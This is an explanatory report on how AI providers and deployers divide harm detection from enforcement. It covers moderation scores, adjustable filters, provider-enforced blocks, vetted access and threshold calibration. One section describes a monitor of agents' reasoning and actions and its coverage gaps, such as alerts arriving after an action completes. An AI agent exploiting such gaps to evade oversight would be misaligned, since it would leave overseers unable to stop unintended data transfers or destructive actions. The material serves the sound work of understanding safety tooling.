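# Separating harm detection from enforcement between AI providers and deployers

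## What does it mean to separate detecting harm from acting on it?

Companies that sell access to AI models often also run software that checks text and images for signs of harm. Sometimes the company itself blocks the content this software flags. In other cases it only reports the result to the business that built the product, and that business decides whether to block the content, warn someone, ask a person to review it, or do nothing. One organisation then handles detection while another handles enforcement, meaning any action taken in response to a flag.

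The provider is the company that supplies the AI model or the harm-checking software, usually through an API, which lets one company's programs call another's. The deployer is the business or community that builds a product on that service, and the end user is the person who uses the product. The harm-checking software is usually a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to estimate whether a piece of content belongs to a category such as harassment. Any output from this software, such as a score, flag, category label or alert, is a risk signal.

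### One request from start to finish

OpenAI added this kind of reporting, which it calls inline moderation, to its two main text-generation interfaces on 4 June 2026, according to its *Changelog*.

Suppose a business runs a homework-help app on an OpenAI model, and a student types "I want to harm myself". The app's server sends OpenAI the message with one extra field, `moderation`, which names the classifier to use. The model answers just as it would have without the field. As OpenAI writes in its developer guide, "The model still generates normally." The classifier scores the student's message and the model's answer.

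A single reply contains the answer and two sets of results, one for the input and one for the output. Each set has an overall yes-or-no flag. It also has a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1, showing the classifier's confidence, for each of thirteen categories ranging from harassment to graphic violence. Agentgateway's *OpenAI moderation*, the documentation for software that sits between applications and AI models, includes a sample reply to this message. In the sample, the classifier flags the input for self-harm, intent to self-harm and violence, but doesn't flag the output, which opens with "I'm really sorry to hear that".

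At this point nobody has done anything about the student. The answer is on the app's server, and OpenAI's part is over. The business could show the answer unchanged, put a crisis line above it, alert a counsellor, or discard the scores unread. The programmers who wrote the app chose among these options in advance, possibly without imagining this student.

OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the technical reference for one of the two interfaces, lists a "block" mode as well as a "score" mode, with separate settings for input and output, so the company seems at least to have left room for stopping content inside the same feature. But when agentgateway's developers tried "block" on four OpenAI models, a request with flagged input still returned a finished answer. A deployer that wants to stop a message before the model reads it has to send the message to OpenAI's separate moderation endpoint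 first. OpenAI recommended this to a worried developer in *New feature*, a thread on the company's developer forum.

A score has no effect until someone compares it with a threshold, the score above which an action follows. If the student's message scores 0.4 for intent to self-harm, a homework app with a threshold of 0.3 will alert the counsellor. A tool for novelists with a threshold of 0.8 would let the same message through, which may well be right for novelists. Lowering a threshold brings more false positives (harmless items the system flags), and raising it brings more false negatives (harmful items it misses). According to OpenAI's guide, an answer that refuses a dangerous request can trigger a false positive because it talks about the danger.

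### Five steps that can belong to different parties

Handling the student's message involved five tasks: writing the policy, detecting harm, deciding what to do, acting and keeping the record. A single company can do all five, but inline moderation divides them between companies.

Someone first has to write down what counts as harm. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's classifier, lists designing the categories and the instructions for human labellers among the steps a working system depends on. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), for example, defines hostility towards a religious group as hate, but the same hostility towards chess players as harassment. The homework business had no say in these definitions, but it does write a second policy of its own, about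 what to do when each category comes up. If it disagrees with how OpenAI defined a category, it can change its threshold for that category, but not the definition.

To detect harm, a classifier produces an estimate about a piece of text, not a finding about the person who wrote it. A student whose message is flagged may be in danger or may be copying a line from a play.

In principle, the deployer decides whether the estimate is high enough to act on, but OpenAI's overall flag already has a cut-off that OpenAI chose. A deployer that blocks whatever OpenAI flags therefore adopts OpenAI's decision along with its detection. Some ready-made tools let a deployer depart from that decision. Mozilla.ai's *OpenAI Moderation Guardrail* rejects content if OpenAI flags it or if the highest category score passes an adjustable threshold, set to 0.5 by default. A deployer using that rule can be stricter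 than OpenAI but not more lenient. The vendor API7's *OpenAI Moderation Guardrails* lets the deployer either follow OpenAI's overall decision or set a separate threshold for each category.

Acting means carrying out the decision, and the same signal can lead to very different actions. Agentgateway can send each message to OpenAI's moderation endpoint and return an error instead of an answer if the message is flagged. With one setting changed to "Audit", it records the classifier's result and passes the message on unchanged.

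Under inline moderation, neither company has a full record by default of what the classifier found and what happened next. OpenAI produced the scores but cannot see what appeared on the student's screen, while the business knows what appeared but has the scores only if it saved them. One developer in the forum thread advises others to log each moderation result with the request and the user who made it, partly to protect themselves. If OpenAI ever bans the account, the log is some evidence that the deployer screened its inputs.

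### Four arrangements

Depending on who takes which step, the relation between provider and deployer falls into one of four arrangements.

The provider can both detect harm and block it. OpenAI's *Chat*, the reference page for its other interface, includes a code that OpenAI returns to the deployer when its own content filters have omitted part of an answer. The deployer learns that something is missing but has no decision to make. A restriction like this is a provider minimum if the provider enforces it on every deployer, regardless of the deployer's settings.

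The provider can detect harm and let the deployer decide how to respond, as in the homework example. This is the arrangement that fully separates detection from enforcement.

Both the provider and the deployer can detect harm and act on it. OpenAI asks deployers to send a safety identifier with each request. This is a stable code, made by hashing a username or email address, that lets OpenAI tell end users apart without learning who they are. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says that after a high-confidence violation of its policies, OpenAI answers later GPT-5 requests carrying that identifier with an error. The block also depends on the deployer, because a blocked person can open a new account in the app and get a new identifier, and only the deployer can recognise them. The deployer has a strong reason to try, since its whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations.

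Finally, the deployer can run its own classifier. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of safety classification models that anyone can download and run on their own machines. A deployer that uses them writes the policy, sets the rules and keeps the results, and no provider has to see the content. A developer in the forum thread had a halfway arrangement, and had for months been using a general-purpose vision model with home-made instructions to find toxic uploads and take them down. Another participant thought this was reckless because it meant sending the worst images to an ordinary AI model under the developer's own account.

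Most real products mix these arrangements. The homework app can request inline scores and run its own word list, while OpenAI's filters and account blocks still apply to it. So it makes more sense to ask which arrangement governs a given harm than which one a company has. The developer who opened the forum thread complained that inline scores help a deployer avoid showing bad output but don't protect it from OpenAI, which may still penalise the account for what its users send in. A deployer that uses the scores to set up the second arrangement can therefore still end up in the third.

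### From email blocklists to model APIs

Separating detection from enforcement is a practice older than AI models, and it is longest established in email. A DNS-based blocklist is a published list of internet addresses that its operator associates with spam or other abuse. The receiving mail server looks up the sender's address in the list when a message arrives. Spamhaus, which has compiled such lists for more than 25 years, says the mail administrator can reject a matching message or accept it and tag it for further filtering.

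Lewis and Sergeant (2012), in *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices*, date the first public DNSBL to 1997 and count more than 700 by the time they wrote. They note that a list blocks nothing unless someone uses it, and they tell administrators who do that "responsibility for filter decisions remains ultimately with you, the postmaster". In their view, the operator may list whatever it likes, so long as it states its criteria clearly and accurately. An administrator may also treat a listing as one factor in a combined score, much as a deployer can with a moderation score today. Wide use of the first list hindered spammers who sent from fixed addresses, but it also led spammers to relay their mail through other people's poorly secured servers.

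Perspective API applied the idea to the text of comments rather than to senders. Jigsaw, a technology incubator inside Google's parent company Alphabet, launched it on 23 February 2017 (Engadget, *Alphabet fights toxic comments with machine learning*, 2017). It scored reader comments for "toxicity", which Jigsaw defined as rudeness or unreasonableness likely to make someone leave a discussion. It was trained on hundreds of thousands of comments that human reviewers had labelled. Publishers decided what to do with the scores. Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017) lists some of the options Jigsaw had in mind: passing high-scoring comments to moderators, showing commenters their score as they typed, or letting readers sort a discussion by toxicity. The New York Times, an early tester, wanted to use the scores to speed up its human moderators,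 who reviewed every comment and could therefore open only about a tenth of its articles to discussion. By February 2021 the service was handling 500 million requests a day (Jigsaw, 2021). Jigsaw will switch it off at the end of December 2026.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint followed on 10 August 2022. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) presented it in *New and improved content moderation tooling* as a way for developers to avoid building and maintaining their own classifiers. OpenAI offered it free for checking content that its models had generated. An early customer, Inworld, used it to keep its AI-driven virtual characters suitable for their audiences. The endpoint required a separate call, but in June 2026 it became possible to receive the moderation scores with the model's answer.

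An important difference from the earlier cases is that OpenAI can act on the harm it detects. Spamhaus does not run the mail servers that consult its lists, and Jigsaw did not run the Times's comment pages, so they could only advise. OpenAI generates the text that it scores, and it can withhold an answer or close an account. When it leaves a decision to the deployer, it is choosing not to use that power, and it can make that choice for some harms and not others. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, for example, OpenAI itself can limit access while it reviews suspicious activity on its most capable cybersecurity models.

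### What each side can see

The main argument for leaving a decision to the deployer is that it may know more about the context. The homework business may know that the student is fourteen, that the class is reading a play about suicide this month, and that the same account sent something similar last week. OpenAI has only the text of the request, including any context the deployer chose to put in it.

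The provider's advantage is that it serves many deployers, so it can notice when a trick for extracting weapon instructions has appeared in a dozen unrelated products, even if each deployer saw it only once and dismissed it. The provider still can't see everything, and some of the gaps are up to deployers to fill. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends safety identifiers for products with individual users but does not require them, and without them OpenAI has a harder time telling one persistent abuser from a hundred ordinary customers. Each deployer also creates its own identifiers, so a person who uses two apps may well look like two people. Someone who spreads a harmful project over several apps and providers might not stand out to any of them.

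Under this arrangement, the provider, which is better placed to see a pattern, sends a risk signal to the deployer, which is better placed to judge a case. Evidence is needed on whether this makes people safer than they would be if the provider acted on the signal itself. The API's design cannot provide that evidence, because the API works the same way whether or not the score is right and whether or not anyone at the deployer reads it.

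## What do AI providers hand to deployers, and what do they keep?

As of late 2026, the large providers give deployers control over some kinds of harmful content and keep control over others. OpenAI's moderation scores block nothing and leave that decision to the deployer. The filters that Google, Microsoft and Amazon offer with their models block content, but the deployer can choose how readily. Deployers have no setting to turn off the classifiers that OpenAI and Anthropic run to catch dangerous biology and hacking.

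### Scores that block nothing

OpenAI tells deployers to treat moderation scores as "signals for your application's policy, not as an automatic blocking decision". That leaves the business behind the homework app to deal with several gaps in the scores.

If the app streams its answers, showing each word as the model produces it, OpenAI sends the scores for both the student's message and the answer only once the answer is finished. By then the student may have read most of it. A business that wants to check an answer before anyone sees it has to hold the text back until the end, which gives up the speed of streaming. Otherwise it can only take back text the student may have already read.

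If OpenAI can't complete a moderation step, the reply may contain an error instead of scores. The business therefore needs to set a rule in advance for whether an unscored answer goes to the student. OpenAI's sample code stops with an error when scores are missing. A programmer who checks only whether something was flagged could easily let unscored text through.

The classifier also doesn't score everything the model reads. Many products give the model tools, which are functions it can call to do things like search a database or send an email. The classifier scores what the model sends to a tool and what the tool sends back, if these appear in the conversation, but not the tool's name, description or schema (the format its inputs must follow). If a deployer connects a tool that someone else wrote, harmful text in the tool's description reaches the model without being scored.

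The classifier can check images for violence, self-harm and sexual content, but it checks for the remaining categories, including sexual content involving minors, only in text. When a user uploads a picture with no text, each text-only category gets a score of 0 even though the classifier ran no check for it, and a deployer could mistake this for a clean result. A separate field in the reply lists the kinds of input that each score covers, but a programmer has to know to look there. The classifier doesn't handle audio.

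### Filters that the deployer can adjust

Google's filters for its Gemini models can block content as well as rate it. *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide for developers on Google's Firebase app platform, describes four main categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Google's classifiers rate each prompt and answer as negligible, low, medium or high in each category, and the deployer picks the rating at which blocking starts.

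The deployer can also choose to block nothing. Google still returns its ratings under the BLOCK_NONE setting, but not under OFF. BLOCK_NONE is an annotate-only mode, in which a filter reports what it finds but blocks nothing. Google recommends BLOCK_NONE to deployers that already run their own moderation and mentions no approval step, though it reminds them that its Prohibited Use Policy still applies.

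According to Google's *Safety settings*, adjustable filtering is off by default on Gemini 2.5 and later models because Google considers them safe enough without it for most uses. That page covers a different interface to the Gemini models, with settings that range from blocking most doubtful content to off but include nothing like BLOCK_NONE. Whether a deployer can get the ratings without the blocking therefore seems to depend on which interface it uses.

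Microsoft is stricter about who may change the settings. Its guardrails for models on its Foundry platform cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Customers can set them to flag content of low severity and above, medium severity and above, or high severity only. Only customers Microsoft has approved can turn them off. Others can override the standard controls for these four harms with new settings, but can't delete the controls.

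Microsoft seems to have reversed the labels for its levels. It calls the low setting "least restrictive", although that setting flags the most content, and the high setting "most restrictive". A customer who chose "high" for safety would let through everything except the most severe material.

The word "medium" also means different things at the two companies. Microsoft grades how severe the content is, while the Gemini API blocks content based on how likely it is to be unsafe. Google gives the example of "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might get a higher probability of being unsafe, though a reader may well find the second more severe. So a deployer that moves from one provider to the other can't simply copy its settings.

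Microsoft also has an annotate-only mode. In 2025 it said customers needed approval to use this mode for the four main harms. Its 2026 documentation lists "annotate" as an action for models but mentions approval only for turning a control off or deleting it. Customers probably still need approval to annotate without blocking, since that is close to turning the control off. For optional detectors, such as the one for jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's rules), customers can choose between annotating and filtering.

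Approval may depend more on the customer's commercial standing than on its product. In *Azure OpenAI API*, a thread on Microsoft's support forum, Bell (2026) wrote on behalf of a startup whose work necessarily involves sensitive material. The startup had loosened its filters as far as it could, but Microsoft's filter still blocked a prompt that the startup considered harmless, even after staff had removed everything that might be misread. Microsoft rejected the startup's application for modified guardrails, giving the reason as "Unmanaged", and said it wasn't accepting applications for managed status. This is only one customer's account, but if Microsoft applies the rule generally, larger deployers can apply for signals without blocks, while small ones can't get them even with a good reason.

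Agents make the settings harder to follow. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools as it goes. On Foundry, a guardrail assigned to an agent completely replaces the underlying model's guardrail. In Microsoft's example, the model has a violence control but the agent's guardrail has none for tool calls, so Microsoft doesn't scan the agent's tool calls for violence. Annotate-only mode isn't available for agents, so any control that applies to an agent also blocks the content it flags.

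A filter that the customer can't remove may still fail to run. As of 2025, if Microsoft's filter was down or too slow, the request went through unfiltered and the reply included an error message to that effect. A deployer that relies on the filter has to check each reply for this message.

Amazon Bedrock, a service that sells access to models from several companies, leaves more to the customer. The customer builds a guardrail, chooses how strictly it treats each category, and attaches it to requests. Since 2025, customers have also been able to run a guardrail in detect mode, which reports what the guardrail would have done but doesn't block anything.

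### Blocks that the deployer can't switch off

In addition to its adjustable filters, Google has built-in protections against severe harms, including child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. These provider minimums apply to every prompt and answer, and deployers cannot modify them.

OpenAI's equivalent for biology and chemistry acts on people and organisations as well as single requests, and its penalties escalate. OpenAI introduced these checks with GPT-5 and still describes them in terms of that model, although its sample code now calls a GPT-6 model.

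For an individual end user, OpenAI's mildest step is to delay a streamed answer while it runs further checks. It suggests that apps show a loading spinner so the wait doesn't look like a fault. If the request fails the checks, it ends and the user gets no answer. The harshest step is the block on the user's safety identifier, which OpenAI says it currently cannot lift.

OpenAI follows a similar sequence for whole organisations. It sorts requests by risk, and if an organisation's requests repeatedly reach the high-risk levels, it returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

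The deployer doesn't receive a score in this process and can't set a threshold. It receives errors, the email, and notices about individual identifiers, which it can route to its own support or investigation staff. Since 23 June 2026, OpenAI has also provided a dashboard that lists blocked requests by safety identifier. These are all much more useful to a deployer that sends identifiers.

OpenAI may temporarily limit access to models it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to grade dangerous capabilities. If a deployer sends user identifiers, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and human review. If the deployer doesn't send them, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation. The suspension normally lasts seven days.

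Some customers have a zero-data-retention agreement, under which OpenAI doesn't store their content. They face the same suspensions, but OpenAI may also refuse individual requests, sometimes partway through a streamed answer. This is probably because OpenAI has no stored conversations to review later, so it has to judge each request as it comes.

Anthropic gives the deployer a reason and an alternative. When one of its classifiers declines a request, the reply is marked as a refusal and usually names a policy area. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five:

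- "cyber", for requests that could enable hacking
- "bio", for requests that could enable biological harm
- "frontier_llm", for help with developing competing AI models
- "reasoning_extraction", for attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning
- "general_harms", for everything else in Anthropic's usage policy

A named category gives a deployer less information than a score does, because the deployer can't compare it with a threshold. It is also easy to miss. Anthropic sends a refusal as a successful reply, so a deployer that monitors only its error rate won't notice a rise in refusals.

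These classifiers are always on and can interrupt an answer partway through. When this happens, Anthropic tells the deployer to discard the partial text. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that the refusals will continue unless the deployer removes or rephrases the turn that caused them. Claude may also decline a request in ordinary prose, without a classifier being triggered. These answers have no refusal marker, so a deployer that counts only marked refusals will undercount how often its users are refused.

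The deployer chooses what happens after a refusal. Suppose a software company's tool sends Claude Fable 5 a question about a piece of malware, and the classifier declines it under the "cyber" category. If the company has switched on default fallback, Anthropic reruns the request on the Claude model it recommends for that category. The reply identifies the model that answered. The company can instead choose up to three fallback models from Anthropic's list of permitted alternatives. After a switch, Anthropic can send later requests in the same conversation directly to the fallback model for about an hour.

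Some categories have no recommended fallback, and in those the refusal stands by default. For requests to reproduce the model's reasoning, Anthropic advises the deployer to rewrite the prompt. Anthropic says it matches each model's safeguards to its capabilities, apparently because a less capable model can safely answer some questions that a stronger one shouldn't. The deployer chooses which model answers, but only from those Anthropic has already allowed.

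### Exceptions for vetted customers

Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. A tester asks an AI model for much the same things as a criminal would, so the right answer depends heavily on context. Anthropic and OpenAI keep this decision themselves instead of leaving it to the deployer. They check who the customer is and relax the safeguards for those they approve.

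Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, for up to 75 approved users. Specialized Access covers testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, for up to 25 approved users, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits some activities, including denial-of-service attacks, extortion and the mass destruction of data.

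Anthropic's approval to use Claude with looser safeguards covers only an organisation's internal work unless the organisation applies separately for each service it sells. It can apply for services in which its own staff use Claude and give customers the finished work, or for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model, such as a security firm's chatbot.

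OpenAI's cybersecurity programme ties each approval to particular people or services, projects and models, and requires a second approval for OpenAI's specialist models. In biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers selected institutions a less restricted version of its services after reviewing their governance and biosecurity. In describing the programme, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause a lot of friction for some legitimate researchers. OpenAI also offers a model built for biology in two tiers with different biological safeguards. It decides which access an organisation qualifies for based on the organisation's application, according to *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

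### Alerts about the model's own mistakes

The checks described so far look for harmful content or harmful users. OpenAI's misalignment monitoring instead looks for an agent that has misunderstood its instructions and is about to, say, delete the wrong files or send private data to the wrong place. OpenAI introduced it with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the system reviews the model's reasoning and actions while the agent works. A flag means someone should look at what the agent did, but it doesn't establish that the agent disobeyed or that the user broke a rule.

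This is a mixed case, because OpenAI stops some conversations itself and only reports others. The difference lies in how the deployer's software keeps track of a conversation. OpenAI can block further steps if it can recognise the next request as a continuation of the same conversation. It can do this when the deployer uses any of three features:

- persisted reasoning, which carries the model's earlier reasoning over to the next request
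- a WebSocket, which is a connection that stays open between requests
- OpenAI's compaction, which shortens long conversation histories

If the deployer's requests to the Responses API, the newer of OpenAI's two text-generation interfaces, use none of these, OpenAI can send an alert but won't stop anything automatically. The monitoring doesn't cover the older interface, Chat Completions, but this gap is limited because Astra can call tools only through the Responses API. Still, two businesses could run the same agent on the same task and get different protection because one of their programmers made a technical choice based on cost or speed.

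OpenAI notifies the deployer of an alert by webhook, an automatic message to a web address the deployer has set up. The message contains only an ID, which the deployer uses to fetch the alert. According to OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert*, the alert includes the type of concern, the model, and codes that let the deployer find the affected work in its own records. The type is a potentially unintended data transfer, data access or destructive activity, or "other". The alert also includes whether OpenAI registered a block, but OpenAI cautions that a registered block doesn't confirm that the agent stopped.

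An agent may finish an action before the alert about it arrives, because the monitoring runs alongside the agent and doesn't check each step beforehand. Stopping the conversation doesn't restore a deleted file. OpenAI therefore tells deployers to keep asking a person to approve consequential actions. In practice, this makes the deployer's approval step the main protection against irreversible damage.

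A deployer cannot resume a stopped API conversation, even if it thinks the monitoring made a mistake. By contrast, OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that some users of the company's own products can resume a paused chat after reading the findings and deciding that the agent acted correctly.

### Classifiers that run without a provider

A provider that releases an open-weight (downloadable) classifier, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, keeps no control over it. gpt-oss-safeguard checks each item against the deployer's policy and returns a judgement with its reasoning. Llama Guard, which Meta first released in December 2023, labels a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe and lists any categories the text violates. The deployer can change these categories by editing the instructions.

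This solves some of the problems above. A startup in the position Bell describes could define for itself what counts as a violation, without going through an approval process. But it would need the computing power and staff to run the classifier, and it would still be subject to any blocks on the model that writes its answers. Only a deployer that also downloads and runs that model is free of provider minimums altogether, but then no provider can spot patterns of abuse across customers.

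### Which harms do providers keep?

According to their documentation, AI providers generally let deployers handle harms that depend on context and keep some control over those that could be catastrophic. OpenAI, Google and Amazon leave harassment, hate, sexual content and violence largely to deployers, whose products differ in what they can reasonably allow. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all keep some control over weapons or dangerous biology, and over cyberattacks. There seems to be little reason for two chat apps to differ on whether to provide working instructions for a nerve agent.

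The providers seem to separate levels of severity within a topic, though, rather than dividing neatly by topic. One of the categories that OpenAI scores for deployers covers illicit advice that involves violence or getting a weapon. Google's adjustable "dangerous content" category mentions weapons, and its built-in protections also cover dangerous weapons. A single request can therefore give the deployer a score to consider and also trigger a block that the deployer can't control.

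Several cases don't fit this pattern. Cybersecurity depends on context as much as any harm here, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both keep control of it and account for context by approving customers. Microsoft keeps some control over hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, which the other companies mostly leave to deployers. Some of the blocks that providers keep have little to do with catastrophe. Google's *Safety and content filters* lists personally identifiable information among the content that customers can't choose to allow. Anthropic's refusal to help develop competing models rests on its commercial terms, so it seems to protect the company more than the public.

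Child sexual abuse material fits the expected pattern least well. Google always blocks it. OpenAI forbids deployers to send known or suspected images to its ordinary moderation classifier, and offers approved organisations a separate one. OpenAI's *Бележки към версията*, the Bulgarian edition of its release notes, describes this classifier as a way to decide which images people should review first. OpenAI therefore gives deployers a signal even for a very severe harm. This makes sense for images that users upload to the deployer's own service, because they may never pass through an OpenAI model that could refuse them, and only the deployer can remove them or ban the account. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises deployers to consider permanent bans, and to register with NCMEC, the US centre that receives reports of such material, or with a local hotline.

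How severe the harm is explains much of what providers keep, but their business interests and who is in a position to act also explain some of it. The table compares the services on who detects harm, who decides, and whether the deployer can switch enforcement off.

| Service | Who detects | Who decides | Can the deployer switch enforcement off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation scores | OpenAI | Deployer | Nothing to switch off, since the scores block nothing |
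| OpenAI biology and chemistry checks | OpenAI | OpenAI | No, but vetted institutions can get a less restricted service |
| OpenAI cybersecurity checks | OpenAI | OpenAI | No, but approved customers can get access to more capable cyber models |
| OpenAI misalignment monitoring | OpenAI | OpenAI for conversations it can stop, the deployer for the rest | No direct setting, but automatic stopping depends on how the deployer's software keeps track of conversations |
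| Anthropic classifiers | Anthropic | Anthropic declines, then the deployer may use another permitted model | No, but approved organisations get adjusted cybersecurity safeguards |
| Microsoft guardrails for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm | Microsoft | Deployer, by choosing a severity level | Only with Microsoft's approval |
| Google adjustable filters | Google | Deployer | Yes, and they are off by default on Gemini 2.5 and later |
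| Google built-in protections | Google | Google | No |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Amazon | Deployer | Yes |
| gpt-oss-safeguard and Llama Guard | Deployer, on its own machines | Deployer | Yes |

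## How does a deployer turn a risk score into a decision?

When a provider leaves the decision to the deployer, the deployer has to pick a threshold, often without an obvious starting point. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer described an image that OpenAI flagged for violence at a score of only 0.35. The developer was happy to publish pictures with an occasional skull or weapon, and asked whether to ignore flags below 0.5 or set a separate threshold for each category. Another participant replied that OpenAI doesn't publish the scores that trigger its flags, so developers have to guess.

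A deployer can do better than guessing by using a standard method, which requires a judgment of how bad each kind of mistake would be and a risk score that the deployer can read as a probability.

### Weighing a miss against a wrong block

Suppose a message has probability p of being harmful. If the deployer lets it through, there is a chance p that this was a mistake, and the mistake costs whatever a miss costs. If the deployer blocks it, there is a chance 1 − p that it has blocked something harmless. Blocking is the better choice when

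p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a wrong block)

Solving for p gives the threshold:

threshold = cost of a wrong block ÷ (cost of a wrong block + cost of a miss)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general version that also allows correct decisions to have costs. The costs need not be in money. Only their ratio matters here, so the deployer only has to decide how many wrong blocks it would accept to prevent one miss. It can be right to act on something that is probably harmless. Elkan's example is refusing a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

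If a miss is 20 times as bad as a wrong block for a children's app, the app's threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or about 0.05. For a harm-reduction forum, where people who use drugs swap advice on staying safe, a wrong block might be worse than a miss. Much of the forum's ordinary conversation resembles the content a classifier is meant to detect, and blocking a warning about a contaminated batch could get someone hurt. If a wrong block is twice as bad as a miss, the forum's threshold is 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67.

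Now suppose the children's app and the forum both have to use a threshold of 0.2. If the app receives 1,000 messages that each have a 15% chance of being harmful, it should block them all, for a loss of about 850 from blocking harmless messages. Under the common threshold it lets them through, and the 150 or so harmful ones bring a loss of 3,000. If the forum receives 1,000 messages that each have a 40% chance of being harmful, it should let them through, for a loss of about 400. The common threshold blocks them, and the 600 or so wrong blocks bring a loss of 1,200. Moving the common threshold doesn't solve this, because anything between 0.05 and 0.67 is too high for the app and too low for the forum.

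This is a good argument for letting deployers set their own thresholds, but it relies on them judging honestly how bad each kind of mistake is, including any harm to people who don't use their product. Default thresholds also depend on such a judgment. The default of 0.5 in Mozilla.ai's tool, for example, is right only for a deployer that considers false positives and false negatives equally bad.

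### When a score is not a probability

The formula works only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that of the items it scores 0.3, about 30% are harmful. Many classifiers only rank content, so an item scored 0.6 is more likely to be harmful than one scored 0.3, but not necessarily twice as likely. A ranking is enough for deciding what to check first, but the deployer can't use it to find which score matches a threshold probability of 0.05 or 0.67.

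Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, tested Jigsaw's Perspective on tweets directed at candidates in the UK's 2017 general election. They drew 1,000 tweets spread evenly across the range of scores, and five annotators labelled each one. Perspective ranked the tweets well, but its scores were much higher than the probability that a tweet was toxic. A score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of about 0.2.

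If the harm-reduction forum received messages like these and set its blocking threshold at 0.67, it would block those scored 0.7, and about four in five of them would be harmless. By the forum's own reckoning, blocking one of these messages would cause a loss of 1.6 on average, compared with 0.2 for letting it through.

A deployer can fix this without a new classifier by labelling a sample of its own content and fitting a curve that converts each score into the share of items that turned out to be harmful. When Vidgen and colleagues tried this on tweets they had held back, the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual label, fell from 0.25 to 0.06. The curve doesn't make the classifier better at telling toxic tweets from harmless ones, because it leaves their order unchanged.

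The new probabilities also depend on who labelled the sample. One annotator called 12 of the 1,000 tweets toxic and another called 103 toxic, so a deployer should label its sample according to its own policy. It may also have to repeat this work, because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and warns that rules based on the scores may need recalibrating.

Some providers don't intend their scores as probabilities. *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, a post on DeepLearning.AI's forum, quotes an older version of OpenAI's documentation, which warned that its scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". AWS's *Score definitions* describes a severity score on Amazon Bedrock with six possible values from 0 to 1. It measures how strongly the content matches a category, not the model's confidence. A severity score could help a deployer estimate how much harm a miss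 would cause, but it would be a mistake to use it as p.

Deployers that run their own classifier face similar problems. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine safety classifiers built on language models. Even the best models had an average gap of more than 10 percentage points between their confidence and their accuracy. Most of the errors the researchers plotted came from overconfidence.

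*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a classifier that reasons before it answers gave 99.8% of items a score of zero or one. The children's app and the forum would get almost identical decisions from it whatever thresholds they chose. A classifier in the same paper that outputs only a label had a gap of 4.3 points, which a simple correction reduced to 1.5.

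Recalibration also helps little when a classifier produces only a few distinct scores. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) had two older general-purpose models rate emails for phishing. Claude Sonnet 4 produced only 11 distinct scores, and GPT-4o only 10. Rescaling the scores can't separate emails that share one, so in their tests the threshold divided the emails in the same place as before.

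The researchers tried a method that doesn't need probabilities. The deployer scores messages it knows are harmless (2,000 in their experiment) and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of harmless messages, such as 1%, should trigger an action. With Claude, this cut the share of legitimate emails flagged from 4% to 0.8%, but the share of phishing and spam caught also fell, from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, the share caught fell to 56.4%, which they considered too low for real use.

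The method limits how often harmless messages are wrongly blocked, as long as future harmless messages resemble the sample, but it doesn't guarantee how many harmful messages it will catch. It therefore suits the forum better than the children's app.

### Rare harms and false alarms

Even a fairly accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if harm is rare. How often a flag is correct depends on the base rate, which is the share of all content that is actually harmful. In an audit of commercial moderation services, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, ran Perspective on 50,000 online comments from a public dataset called Civil Comments. Half of the comments were toxic. Perspective caught 79.1% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the harmless ones. Here is what those two rates would mean for 10,000 comments at different base rates:

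| Share of comments that are toxic | Toxic comments flagged | Harmless comments flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,955 | 165 | 96% |
| 10% | 791 | 297 | 73% |
| 1% | 79 | 327 | 19% |

The classifier is equally accurate in every row. But when only 1% of comments are toxic, there are 99 harmless comments for each toxic one, so a small error rate on the harmless comments produces more flags than all the toxic comments do. A deployer that chose a classifier based on its results on balanced test data could find that a larger share of its flags are false than it expected.

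Whether 19% is good enough depends on how heavily the deployer weighs each kind of error. With no filter, the children's app would lose 2,000 from the 100 toxic comments in the bottom row. If it blocked everything flagged, it would lose only about 750, from 327 wrong blocks at 1 each and about 21 misses at 20 each, so the filter is well worth having. The forum would do better to ignore the flags than to block every flagged comment, because it would lose 100 instead of roughly 675.

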